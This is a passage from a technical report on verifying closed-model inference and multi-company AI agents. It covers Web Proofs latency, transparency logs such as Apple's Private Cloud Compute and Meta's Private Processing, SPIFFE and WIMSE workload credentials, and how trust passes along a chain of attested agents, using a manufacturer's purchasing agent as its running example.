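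| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

The proxy adds almost no delay. Grigor and colleagues report that a call with Web Proofs typically takes less than 3 times as long as a direct call. This is true of the early rounds, but four of the five models exceed it in the late ones. The claim holds up better over a whole session. Thirty-two notarised rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, against about 58 seconds for thirty-two direct calls at the single-call speed. This comparison somewhat understates the time for direct calls, which would also slow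 down as the conversation grew. The delay depends on the length of the transcript, not the size of the model, so it is proportionally largest for small, fast models.

The system's performance comes partly from opening a fresh connection for each message while the previous one is still in use. This cut the initial set-up to about 1.5 seconds and reached thirty-two rounds. A single notarised connection for the whole conversation took 9.8 seconds to set up for six rounds and could not support more. Running the notary inside a TDX enclave lengthened the session by 12%.

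Upload limits may be a bigger problem for the manufacturer than delay. In the tests, the public notary accepted up to 4 kilobytes of uploaded data per session, and the self-hosted ones accepted up to 64. The larger limit is roughly 10,000 words of English, which a few supply agreements could easily exceed.

### A trading agent with two kinds of proof

To test the whole scheme, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that makes periodic investment decisions. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market. It then queries Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision and trades on CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange. With each decision it submits an execution trace that anyone can check against the agent's AID.

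The market data are public, so a TEE proxy proves those calls. The model calls carry an API key and possibly private prompts, so they use Web Proofs. Over 20 runs per setting, a decision took 5.80 seconds with a Web Proof for the model and 4.20 seconds with a proxy. Grigor and colleagues accepted the extra 1.6 seconds to keep the prompts from an intermediary, which seems reasonable for a trader that acts occasionally. The case study shows that the two kinds of proof can be combined in one document and run at a usable speed. It did not test attacks, measure the quality of the trades, or check whether Anthropic's server ran the model named in the AID.

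### The purchasing agent's closed model

Suppose the manufacturer obtains a Web Proof each time the orchestrator asks the closed model to compare offers. The finance director can then confirm that the developer's server received a particular prompt and returned a particular comparison. A reseller could not have answered in the developer's place, because the proof is tied to the server's domain. The proof would therefore expose the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues tested, provided that the AID lists the developer's own domain. The choice of domain matters even in VET's measurements, where the GPT-4o calls went to RedPill. A transcript of those calls shows what RedPill returned, but not what OpenAI returned to RedPill.

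The proof does not show which weights produced the comparison. If the developer answered with a smaller model, or with the right model at lower precision, the notary would still sign the transcript. Anthropic's misrouted Sonnet 4 requests would also have passed, since Anthropic's servers received and answered them. When a response names the model that answered, as with Claude Fable 5's fallbacks, the transcript would preserve the developer's statement, whether or not it is true, and that record could help the manufacturer in a dispute.

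For the discounts, a transcript is even weaker evidence. It can show an auditor exactly which contract terms the orchestrator sent to the closed model, but not what the developer did with them afterwards. The finance director has only the developer's promise on retention.

The manufacturer may not need a notary. Its orchestrator already runs in an enclave, and the measured code there can check the server's certificate, record each request and reply, and put a hash of them in the attestation report, so the orchestrator in effect acts as its own TEE proxy. A separate notary would add little for the finance director, who has access to the source code, but more for a supplier who cannot read that code or who doubts AMD's hardware. For the price-search tool, the same record or a separate proxy is enough to prove where the prices came from, but not that they were right.

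### What would close the gap

Proof of which weights answered has to come from the provider. It could run the model in an enclave whose measured code hashes the weights as it loads them, publish the expected hash beside the model's name, and tie the evidence to each answer. Without seeing the weights, customers would learn that the same model answered today as last month, and that everyone shown the same hash got the same model.

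Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for the last step. The enclave returns a signed receipt that binds the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and data linking the receipt to its attestation. The receipt is evidence, so a verifier still has to judge it. Because it is tied to the answer rather than the connection, it would still be usable if a load balancer ended the TLS session, although the load balancer could read the prompt. The proposal is an individual IETF draft from July 2026. Phala already follows a similar pattern, in which every response carries a receipt identifier, according to its *Private Inference*.

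The provider can also keep its secrets protected. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes mutual attestation, in which the provider verifies the enclave before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and the user verifies the software before sending any data.

The computing overhead looks modest. OpenPcc's protection, on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100, adds a single-digit percentage to the time the GPU takes to run the model. Purely cryptographic proofs take far more computation. Grigor and colleagues cite about 15 seconds to prove one run of an image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the size of a modern language model.

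Running the service would be harder. A provider would need enough confidential GPUs, and OpenAI was still adding capacity for its pilot in November. It would have to bring the API server, billing and routing inside the attested path, or encrypt traffic so that it passes through them unread. Each software update would need a new reference value, and customers would want somebody independent to inspect the code behind it. Providers also read traffic to detect misuse, which they couldn't do with sealed prompts unless the detection ran inside the enclave too. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues that remote attestation and encryption can support safety checks as well as privacy, but presents this as an idea still being explored. A developer with several models and frequent updates might reasonably offer attestation first to a few customers who will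 pay for it, as OpenAI's pilot suggests. The manufacturer would then have to decide whether attestation is worth the price for comparing bearing offers.

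## Transparency logs for fleets of servers

If the developer of the closed model attests its servers, the orchestrator needs a reference value to compare with the evidence. A single hash isn't enough, because a large model API runs on thousands of machines, the developer releases new builds every few weeks, and old and new builds run side by side during each rollout. A load balancer picks the machine, so the orchestrator can't know in advance which hash the evidence will contain.

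If the developer sent customers a list of approved hashes with each release, it could add the hash of an altered build to one customer's list and use that build to read the customer's prompts. The customer would see valid evidence and a matching hash, and nobody else would come across the altered build. A transparency log prevents this by giving everyone the same public list, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

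### Merkle trees and their proofs

A log of this kind keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, in which every entry is a leaf and every higher node is a hash of the two nodes below it. For four entries a, b, c and d, using the SHA-256 hash function:

leaf(x) = SHA-256(0 ‖ x)

node(l, r) = SHA-256(1 ‖ l ‖ r)

root = node(node(leaf(a), leaf(b)), node(leaf(c), leaf(d)))

The prefixes 0 and 1 distinguish the two kinds of hash. Without them, somebody could construct another list with the same root, as Laurie explains in a specification of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for web certificates. Changing any entry changes the root, which the log's operator signs together with the number of entries.

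An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that c is there, the operator supplies leaf(d) and node(leaf(a), leaf(b)). The client hashes c, combines the result with the two supplied values, and compares the outcome with the signed root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries has 20 levels, so the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Downloading the hashes of all the entries would take about 33.6 megabytes. Doubling the size of the log adds 32 bytes to the proof.

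A consistency proof shows that a newer tree extends an older one. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is the hash of the old root and the root of the four new entries, so the operator supplies only the root of the new entries. A client that remembers the old root hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted an old entry, the values would not match. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a working log of system images for Pixel phones that uses both proofs.

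Even with inclusion and consistency proofs, an operator could keep two trees and show one to the public and the other, containing the altered build, to a single victim. The victim's inclusion proofs would pass, and so would the consistency proofs within each tree. This is called a split view, and people can discover it only by comparing the roots they each receive.

A witness is an independent party that remembers the last log root it signed and signs a newer one only after checking a consistency proof between them. Clients accept a root only if at least k of n witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator needs 2k signatures. An honest witness will sign only one of the two roots, so at least 2k − n witnesses must be dishonest. With five witnesses, that means one dishonest witness if clients require three signatures, and three if they require four.

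### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service (PCC) that Apple introduced in 2024 to run AI requests too large for a phone. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokens in the first step of a request.

1. The phone obtains tokens that show it may use the service. Apple signs them blindly, meaning without seeing what it signs, so it should be unable to link a token to an account.
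2. The phone contacts Apple's load balancer through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's network address but cannot read the request. The load balancer sees which model the phone needs but not who is asking.
3. The load balancer returns a small set of servers, which Apple calls nodes, that are likely to be free.
4. The phone checks each node's certificate and compares the node's attested measurements with the software releases in the public log. It discards any node that fails.
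5. The phone encrypts the request and makes the key available only to the nodes that passed.
6. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

In step 4 the phone accepts any build in the log, whereas the database owner in the earlier example compared one hash. Apple can therefore release new software without updating a list of hashes on every phone. The relay and the small set of nodes prevent an attacker who controls one node from steering a chosen person's requests to it, so an attack on one person would require an attack on much of the system.

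Apple promises to publish the image of each production build within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. A build may therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders can inspect it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, download the binaries and run them on a Mac.

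Dittmar and colleagues found that the binaries in a build have no symbols (the names that help a person follow compiled code) and that nobody outside Apple can rebuild them from source. A match with the log shows that a node runs a published image, but not that the image matches the source code Apple has released. In one experiment the team overwrote the signature on a token with zeros, and the node still answered, although the published code contains a check for that signature. In another, a "one-time" token worked between two and five times. These flaws affect who can use the service and did not expose anyone's request.

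Attestation can also miss part of a node. *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a post on the blog of the software vendor SoftwareSeni, reports a flaw that allowed an attacker to write files with full privileges while a node was starting. The measurement did not cover some configuration files, so the node's hash would have matched the log even after such an attack. According to the post, an outsider found the flaw with Apple's research tools and received $150,000, which is some evidence that publishing the images attracts competent inspectors.

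*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026. The machines there use Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's security chip, but Apple still decides which software its phones will trust. Apple added a second append-only ledger that lists the hardware in the fleet. This ledger shows who owns a machine, which a software log or an attestation report cannot do. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

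### Google and Meta

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models for Pixel phones. Google publishes the digests of the servers' application binaries in a ledger before the servers handle traffic. The phones rely on a different check, in which Google's own systems compare a server's evidence with internal reference values and give the server a secret key if it passes. A phone accepts any server that can prove it holds the key. So Google decides whether a server matches an approved build, and the ledger records what Google says it approved. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence in a later release.

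*OpenPcc* criticises the service because its implementation is closed and no binary is available for inspection. Google did let NCC Group audit it. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on a series of reviews, which excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform and the phone apps. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because the traffic of many users makes the signal noisy.

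Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised in October 2026, describes a service that handles tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages. Meta submits the hash of each component to a log kept by Cloudflare, a separate internet company, which signs it with a timestamp and a running number. The WhatsApp app contains Cloudflare's public key. When the app connects, the server's certificate includes its AMD evidence and Cloudflare's signatures, and the app sends data only if everything matches.

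Each kind of component has its own section of the log, called a namespace, so a build approved for one service cannot pass as a build for another. Entries also expire, after weeks for the base system and after months for the models. The log keeps every build, including those with known flaws, so without expiry a client that accepted any logged build would accept a flawed one. Meta can also withdraw a build through a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Each signature on the list lasts 24 hours, so a dishonest host that withheld newer lists might keep a withdrawn build in use for up to a day.

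Meta notes that this is a simple list kept by a third party, not a Merkle tree. The app can verify that Cloudflare signed a hash, but it has no consistency proof to detect whether Cloudflare deleted an entry or showed different lists to different people. For WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys, Cloudflare instead acts as an outside auditor and checks proofs. Cloudflare has less reason than Meta to hide a malicious build, but the design still depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

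Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings, eight of them high-severity, from 12 engineer-weeks of work. Several concerned the log. The software did not enforce the namespaces, entries did not expire, and one check could fail silently. Meta fixed the first two of these problems. Hess and colleagues also list reliance on one central honest party as a finding, and they warn that the public cannot fully verify the system because outsiders cannot rebuild the images. They also found that the evidence was not tied to Meta's own machines. Meta's current log has a namespace for its chips' certificates.

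| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who publishes the list | Apple | Google | Cloudflare, from hashes that Meta submits |
| What the client checks | That the server's measurements match a release in the log | That the server holds a key Google gave it | Cloudflare's signature on each component, its expiry date and the revocation list |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production image, after a delay of up to 90 days | Digests of the binaries | Program images, for eligible researchers, but not the models or system prompts |

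Even the private entries in Meta's log are useful. Outsiders cannot examine the model, but the log includes its hash, so Meta could not replace the model without adding a new entry.

### Signed statements and receipts

Apple, Google and Meta each built their own system, and a client written for one cannot check another. The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group has designed a general version that any company could use.

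1. An issuer, such as the document-hosting firm, writes a statement about a product. It may contain the hash of a build, a list of the build's components or the result of a security test. The issuer signs it.
2. The issuer submits the signed statement to a transparency service. The service checks it against a published registration policy, which might specify who may issue statements about which products.
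3. The service appends the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof together with the service's signature on the root.
4. The issuer distributes the statement with its receipt. A client that holds the public keys of the issuer and the service can check both without contacting either.

For the contract store, the receipt could be sent with the attestation evidence. The orchestrator would compare the hash in the evidence with the hash in the signed statement, then check the receipt. It would need two long-lived public keys but no list of builds. A SCITT service is supposed to show everyone the same log, but a receipt alone cannot prove that it does, so somebody still has to compare roots. In October 2025 the SCITT architecture was still an Internet-Draft, late in its review. Later proposals for additions include a log that an operator keeps itself and registers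 with an outside service only at intervals.

Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft argue for such logs in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Few users can judge the code behind a hash, and none can review every update of every service they use. Refusing updates until somebody has reviewed them would leave known flaws unpatched. The paper therefore proposes accountability rather than trying to catch every malicious build in advance. A public ledger records all the code of a confidential service, including its updates, dependencies and build tools, so anyone who later suspects the service can audit exactly what ran. The ledger also runs automatic checks before accepting an entry, for example that a build uses only approved versions of its libraries.

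The argument depends on the operator having something to lose. Microsoft would suffer if researchers found a back door in a logged build, so it has a reason not to ship one. A small firm close to bankruptcy may not care, and a thief with a company's stolen signing key does not risk his own reputation. Accountability also comes after the harm. If a logged build leaks the supply agreements in March and an auditor finds the back door in June, the competitors will have known the discounts for three months.

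### What a log entry proves

If the client requires a log entry and the witnesses are honest, the finance director can conclude that the server runs a build its operator has publicly committed to, and that other customers can see the same entry. The operator cannot run a special build for her company without logging it, or delete the entry afterwards.

A log entry does not establish that anyone has inspected the build or that it is safe, since an operator can log malicious software as easily as any other. The model servers on RedPill that let the operator log in as administrator would have produced valid entries. Someone still has to obtain the image and find the problem.

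The log also does not protect data that approved code sends elsewhere. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a post on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point about agents in general. He grants that private inference probably protects users from the company that runs the model. But an agent has to search the web and write to other people, and its queries carry facts from the private data it has read. When the model in Meta's system needs current information, it sends a search query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries. Researchers can look for these limits in the published code, but the model chooses the words, and a supplier's name and a discount fit into 100 characters.

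### One log for the whole purchasing agent

The contract store, the model server and the orchestrator belong to three companies, and each could log its builds. A shared log would give the finance director one place to check them. It would also help with suppliers' sub-agents, whose software changes too often for the manufacturer to keep a list of hashes. The manufacturer could instead accept any sub-agent whose attested build has a receipt from a log it trusts and a signature from a supplier it has approved. The manufacturer would no longer need to approve each release, but it would know very little about what the software does.

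Each operator would write its own entries. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people who build logs, distinguishes write-transparent logs, which any outsider can add to, from read-transparent logs, which any outsider can read. An agent's log needs many writers, so its registration policy has to stop outsiders from registering builds in the contract store's name. The number of entries is not an obstacle. If 2,000 companies each logged ten builds a week, the log would take about a year to reach 1,048,576 entries, and each proof would then be 640 bytes.

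The operators of the two parts without enclaves could write entries too. The price-comparison company could log every version of its search tool, but without attestation nothing connects an entry to the machine that answered the query. The receipt would show that the company claimed to run version 4.2. The receipt could help in a lawsuit, but it is not evidence in the sense of RFC 9334. The same is true of the closed model until its developer attests the servers.

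Finding people to watch the log is harder. Each company has a reason to look for false entries under its own name, and the manufacturer could set an alarm for changes in the parts it depends on, but inspecting the builds is expensive. Apple pays bounties, and the data of its hundreds of millions of users make its software interesting to researchers. A document-hosting firm with 40 customers may log its builds faithfully for years without anyone inspecting one. The customers could share the cost of an auditor, who would sign a SCITT statement about each build, and the orchestrator could require the auditor's receipt as well as the firm's. Every urgent patch would then have to wait for the auditor, unless the orchestrator accepted some builds before the audit.

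Apple avoids most of these difficulties because it controls all the software. According to a list of chapters in Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas tracks, a PCC agent can coordinate tools on several nodes, and nodes validate one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device. Apple writes all the log entries and decides which nodes to approve. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that gives the same coverage to an agent whose parts belong to different companies.

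A shared log would also reveal business information. Entries show when a company releases software and, if the statements list components, which libraries it uses, so an attacker can look up which customers still run a vulnerable version. If the manufacturer logged the composition of its agent, competitors could see who stores its contracts. Entries about particular orders would reveal its suppliers. Hashing hides a program image well but not a short value such as a discount, because a competitor who finds the hash can hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The manufacturer can prevent this by joining the value to a long, secret random number before hashing it.

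The companies could restrict who may read the log, as Google's guide suggests for packages that are not yet public, but then fewer readers could notice a bad entry. It would be more practical to log builds publicly, since they change rarely and reveal little, and to keep the record of what the agent did with each order in a separate log that the manufacturer controls.

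## Credentials issued on the strength of attestation

A log entry lets the contract store confirm that the orchestrator's build is public, but the store still has to check the orchestrator's evidence before it releases an agreement. Checking every caller is a lot of work for a small document-hosting firm. Its customers' agents may run on AMD, Intel or Amazon hardware, each with its own evidence format, and the store needs reference values for each customer's software. If 40 customers each release a new orchestrator every month, it has to obtain and approve 480 measurements a year. Each check also takes time, about a third of a second for TDX evidence in Rudy's measurements, and an agent may make dozens of calls during one purchase.

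The store can leave the checking to a broker, a service that examines a program's evidence once and gives the program a short-lived credential. The program presents the credential with each call, and the receiving service only checks an ordinary signature. This resembles the passport model of RFC 9334, except that a credential may contain little more than a name, whereas an attestation result contains a verdict on the evidence. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2021) takes an intermediate approach, defining common fields for attestation results so that a relying party can apply one policy to many kinds of hardware and verifier.

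### SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is an open standard for naming running programs, called workloads. Each name belongs to a trust domain, a group of systems under one authority. SPIRE, the best-known implementation, consists of a server that issues identities and an agent program on every machine, called a "node agent" here because it contains no language model. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a workload on an Amazon virtual machine gets its identity.

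1. An administrator registers the workload with the server. The entry pairs a name with selectors, which are properties that a program must have to receive that name.
2. The node agent starts and sends the server proof of which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On Amazon the proof is usually an identity document that Amazon supplies. The server asks Amazon whether the document is valid and may look up further properties, such as the machine's tags.
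3. The server issues the node agent an identity of its own and sends it the registration entries for its machine.
4. The node agent generates a key pair for each registered workload, and the server signs the certificates. The node agent stores them until a workload asks.
5. A workload requests its identity over a local connection. In workload attestation, the node agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system's kernel and uses it to look up properties such as the user ID and file path.
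6. The node agent compares these properties with the registration entries and returns the matching identity document, called an SVID. It is either a certificate or a signed token, and it contains the workload's name.

SVIDs expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use a copied private key. SPIRE therefore has to replace SVIDs while workloads run. According to a guide by the vendor Evertrust, the node agent's local interface sends each workload its renewed SVID and the current public keys for checking other workloads' SVIDs.

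### Who vouches for what

SPIRE uses the word "attestation" for steps that rest on very different kinds of proof.

| Step | What the proof is | Who or what vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Node attestation, cloud machine | An identity document | The cloud provider |
| Node attestation, Kubernetes cluster | A token from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines | The cluster's own control software |
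| Node attestation, join token | A secret that the server generates for one use | The administrator who installed it |
| Node attestation, TPM | A private key held in the machine's security chip | Hardware, but only for which machine it is |
| Workload attestation | User ID, file path or Kubernetes account | The machine's kernel or its local Kubernetes software |

Only the TPM method in this table uses hardware, and its key identifies the machine but not the software running on it. The cloud identity document is the worst fit for the manufacturer, which chose SEV-SNP to avoid trusting its cloud provider. A dishonest provider could start an altered orchestrator, vouch for the machine, and obtain a genuine SVID in the orchestrator's name.

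SPIRE can load custom plugins, so the manufacturer could write a pair that uses AMD's evidence. The exchange would work like the one for the database password, with the node agent's public key in the report. The plugin on the server would return the launch measurement as a selector, which the orchestrator's registration entry could then require. Each node agent can have only one node attestor, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*, so a manufacturer that also wanted the cloud provider's account information would have to collect it through the same plugin as AMD's evidence.

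Workload attestation would still depend on the kernel, but if the measured image contains the kernel and the node agent, the server has already approved the code it relies on. The SPIRE server needs the same care, because anyone who controls its signing key or registration entries can give the orchestrator's name to any program.

### Releasing a key only to a measured enclave

The plugin works if the node agent runs inside the enclave. If the node agent runs on the host, the orchestrator has to accept a private key from software it doesn't trust. *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads* (Novak and Birkholz, 2026) describes a method that avoids this for services with many identical copies. It uses key release, in which a key store releases a secret only to an enclave that has passed attestation. The first half of the method takes place before any copy starts.

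1. The workload's owner chooses its name and works out the attestation result that a genuine copy should receive.
2. The key store generates a credential key pair and a separate wrapping key. It encrypts the private credential key with the wrapping key and sets a permanent rule that only a matching attestation result can unlock the wrapping key.
3. A credential authority signs a credential containing the name and the public credential key.
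4. The owner gives every copy the credential and the encrypted private key. Neither is secret, since nobody can use them without the wrapping key.

Each copy then obtains the wrapping key for itself.

5. The copy generates a delivery key pair inside its enclave and includes the public half in its evidence.
6. A verifier checks the evidence and returns a signed result that contains the same public key.
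7. The key store compares the result with its rule, encrypts the wrapping key with the public delivery key, and sends it.
8. The copy decrypts the wrapping key and then the private credential key, and can prove that the credential belongs to it.

The software that delivers the files never has access to a usable key. But all the copies share one private key, which creates what Novak and Birkholz call a "break-one-break-all" threat. If one copy leaks the key, the authority has to revoke the credential for all of them. The owner can limit the damage by giving groups of copies separate keys. The key store should also check the signature or timestamp on each result, because a copy might otherwise present an old, mistaken one.

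Key release can also protect secrets for services that do not support attestation. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations running agents on shared API keys at 45.6%. The manufacturer could put its key for the closed model's API into a key store that releases it only to the approved orchestrator. The model's developer would see an ordinary customer key and would not have to change anything. This would stop the cloud provider from using the key, but the manufacturer would learn nothing new about the model.

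### WIMSE

The orchestrator and the contract store belong to different companies, so they need credentials in a format that both can check. The IETF's WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is developing one. A WIMSE identity token contains the workload's name and public key, and the issuer signs it. With each request the workload also sends a proof token, signed with its private key, so a thief who copies only the identity token cannot use it. Both tokens travel in the request headers, so they reach the receiving service even if a load balancer ends the TLS connection on the way.

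WIMSE does not require hardware evidence. Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, call attestation "intentionally defined quite broadly" and give SPIRE as an example, so a WIMSE credential may rest on a cloud provider's identity document. Their architecture also lets an operator install a credential when it creates a workload, without attestation. The issuing domain decides whether a name refers to a service, one program behind it or a single running copy, so the contract store has to know what the manufacturer means by "orchestrator" before it can rely on the name.

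The core documents were nearly complete in the summer of 2026. According to the minutes of the IETF's July meeting, the draft defining the credentials was in last call (the working group's final round of comments), and its editors hoped to finish before the next meeting. The proof-token draft had made no progress since the spring. A separate proposal covered how one domain finds another's public keys, which the architecture leaves open.

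The group has also taken up AI agents. The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) treats an agent as a workload and reuses existing standards instead of inventing protocols. According to the minutes of an IETF meeting in June, it uses SPIFFE to give agents credentials, WIMSE to authenticate them, and OAuth, a standard for granting limited access on somebody's behalf, to delegate authority. In July one participant objected that the draft confused its definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. By 9 September the group had adopted the work and replaced the draft with a document of its own.

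Even a finished standard would cover only part of the problem. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", so a valid credential does not show what the agent inside will do next. It also does not show that the agent is allowed to act. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which decides whether to allow it. Passing authority between companies is harder still because, as Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, the existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and few steps.

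### What a name leaves out

Suppose the contract store attests itself to the document-hosting firm's broker and receives a one-hour token, which it sends to the orchestrator with its replies. The token could be bare, or it could carry attestation evidence in the format that Liu, Zhu and Jin (2026) describe in *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)*.

| What the orchestrator wants to know | Bare token | Token with Liu and colleagues' claims |
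|---|---|---|
| Who is this? | "Contract store", in the firm's domain | The same |
| When did the broker issue the token? | 12:00, expiring at 13:00 | The same |
| What hardware is it on? | Absent | Intel TDX |
| What software is it running? | Absent | Hashes from four TDX registers, and optionally one hash of all four |
| What is the processor's patch level? | Absent | Absent, but the full evidence shows it if the token links to it |
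| When did the hardware sign its evidence? | Absent | Absent, unless the linked evidence contains a trustworthy time |
| What rules did the verifier apply? | Absent | Absent |

The bare token omits details that might change the orchestrator's decision. One broker may require Intel's latest patches while another accepts any genuine processor, and their tokens would look alike. The token's issue date can also be much later than the hardware check. If the broker checks the hardware when the store starts and then renews the token every hour, a token issued in October may rest on evidence from March. A bare token from an attested store also looks the same as one from the price-search tool, which has no enclave but could get a name from an administrator.

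Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Novak and Birkholz want attestation to keep succeeding when a cloud provider upgrades its firmware or an owner makes a minor change to the code, so that harmless updates don't stop credentials from working. They leave open how verifiers should recognise a harmless update.

Liu and colleagues' extra claims let the orchestrator check a token in two ways. The fast check compares the hashes in the token with the orchestrator's own list, which they expect to take less than a millisecond. In the deep check, the orchestrator downloads the linked evidence and verifies the hardware's signature and patch level itself. They advise against putting the full evidence in the token because web headers have limited room. A token with the hashes is roughly 800 to 1,200 bytes.

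The fast check is weaker than it appears because the hashes come from the RTMRs, which software inside the virtual machine fills in, and the token omits the launch measurement (MRTD). Altered firmware could write the expected values into those registers, so the orchestrator has to trust the broker to have checked the MRTD. It also relies on the broker to have confirmed that the store's private key is inside the enclave. Comparing hashes still requires reference values for the store's software. A rule such as "accept only Intel TDX" avoids that requirement but accepts any software running under TDX.

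The format is also unfinished. Liu and colleagues define the hashes for TDX but not yet for SEV-SNP, so the format could describe the store but not the orchestrator. Their March draft was due to expire on 26 September unless they renewed it.

*WIMSE Workload Attestation* (Reddy and Ritz, 2026) instead keeps the evidence separate from the name. The caller sends its identity token, its proof token and either fresh hardware evidence or a verifier's signed result. The evidence contains a one-time identifier from the proof token, which ties it to that request, and the tokens and the evidence must all refer to the same public key. The broker then vouches only for the name, while the processor or the verifier vouches for the machine. If someone on the path removes the evidence, a service whose policy requires it must refuse the request.

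This restores much of the information missing from the bare token, but it adds delay to every call. By Rudy's figures, twenty requests would add about 2.8 seconds on SEV-SNP, where the orchestrator runs, and some 20 seconds on TDX, not counting verification. At the July meeting, one participant argued that the evidence also had to be tied to the session. Reddy replied that the one-time identifier already bound it to the request. Another participant thought evidence about both a platform and a key was very complex. The draft remains an individual proposal and expires on 9 December unless renewed.

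### The broker as a party everyone must trust

The practical case for a broker is strong. One team can keep up with AMD's, Intel's and NVIDIA's formats, certificates and patches for every service that relies on the broker. The contract store would need the public keys of its 40 customers' brokers instead of 480 measurements a year. A customer could move its orchestrator from AMD to Intel hardware without telling the store. Services that would never have implemented attestation themselves could still act on its results.

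But the broker's signature replaces the processor's. The broker can give the orchestrator's name to any program, by mistake or on purpose, and a service that receives only the name cannot detect this. Novak and Birkholz count the key store, the credential authority and the verifier among the parts a workload has to trust. A broker is a more attractive target than a single chip, because its signing key can produce credentials for every service in its domain. If the cloud provider runs the broker, the manufacturer again has to trust the company that its confidential virtual machine was meant to exclude.

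The operator can reduce this trust by running the broker in an enclave. The store would then check the broker's evidence perhaps once a day and rely on the broker's measured code for every credential issued that day. The broker could also record each credential in a transparency log, where the manufacturer could look for ones it never requested. Neither measure helps if the broker's approved rules are too lax, so the rules need to be checked too.

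How far the manufacturer can rely on a bare credential depends on who runs the broker. When the orchestrator asks for a supply agreement, the manufacturer's own broker can vouch for the orchestrator, because the discounts are the manufacturer's and a false credential would harm the manufacturer. The store needs only the name and the manufacturer's instruction to honour it. When the manufacturer is checking the store, a credential from the document-hosting firm's broker gives no more assurance than a verdict from the firm's own verifier, so the manufacturer should insist on the evidence itself.

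## Whether trust passes along a chain of agents

A credential or an attestation result covers only one program, but a purchase can involve programs that the manufacturer never contacts. Suppose the supplier that wins the bearings order runs its agent in an enclave. To settle a delivery date, that agent consults a haulage firm's booking agent, which also runs in an enclave. The booking agent asks for the value of the load in order to insure it. If the booking agent learns that 400 bearings are worth €7,200, it can work out that the manufacturer pays €18 each. A competitor who obtained that figure and knew the list price could work out the discount.

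The finance director verifies the orchestrator, the orchestrator verifies the supplier's agent, and the supplier's agent verifies the booking agent. The director wants to know whether she can rely on the booking agent to keep the value confidential. More generally, if a user U has verified A, A has verified B, and B has verified C, may U rely on C?

### What the inference needs

Those three facts are not enough. U can examine A's evidence, but she knows that A verified B only because she knows what A's code does, and her knowledge that B verified C is more indirect still. The conclusion needs five further premises about A:

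1. A's measured code really checks B, and sends B nothing if the check fails.
2. A's policy, the rule that decides which versions of B pass, is one that U accepts.
3. The check was recent enough for U's purpose.
4. U has agreed to let A vouch for others.
5. The claims mean the same to A as they do to U.

The same five premises must also hold for B, which vouches for C. A chain of three agents therefore depends on ten premises, and each further agent adds five.

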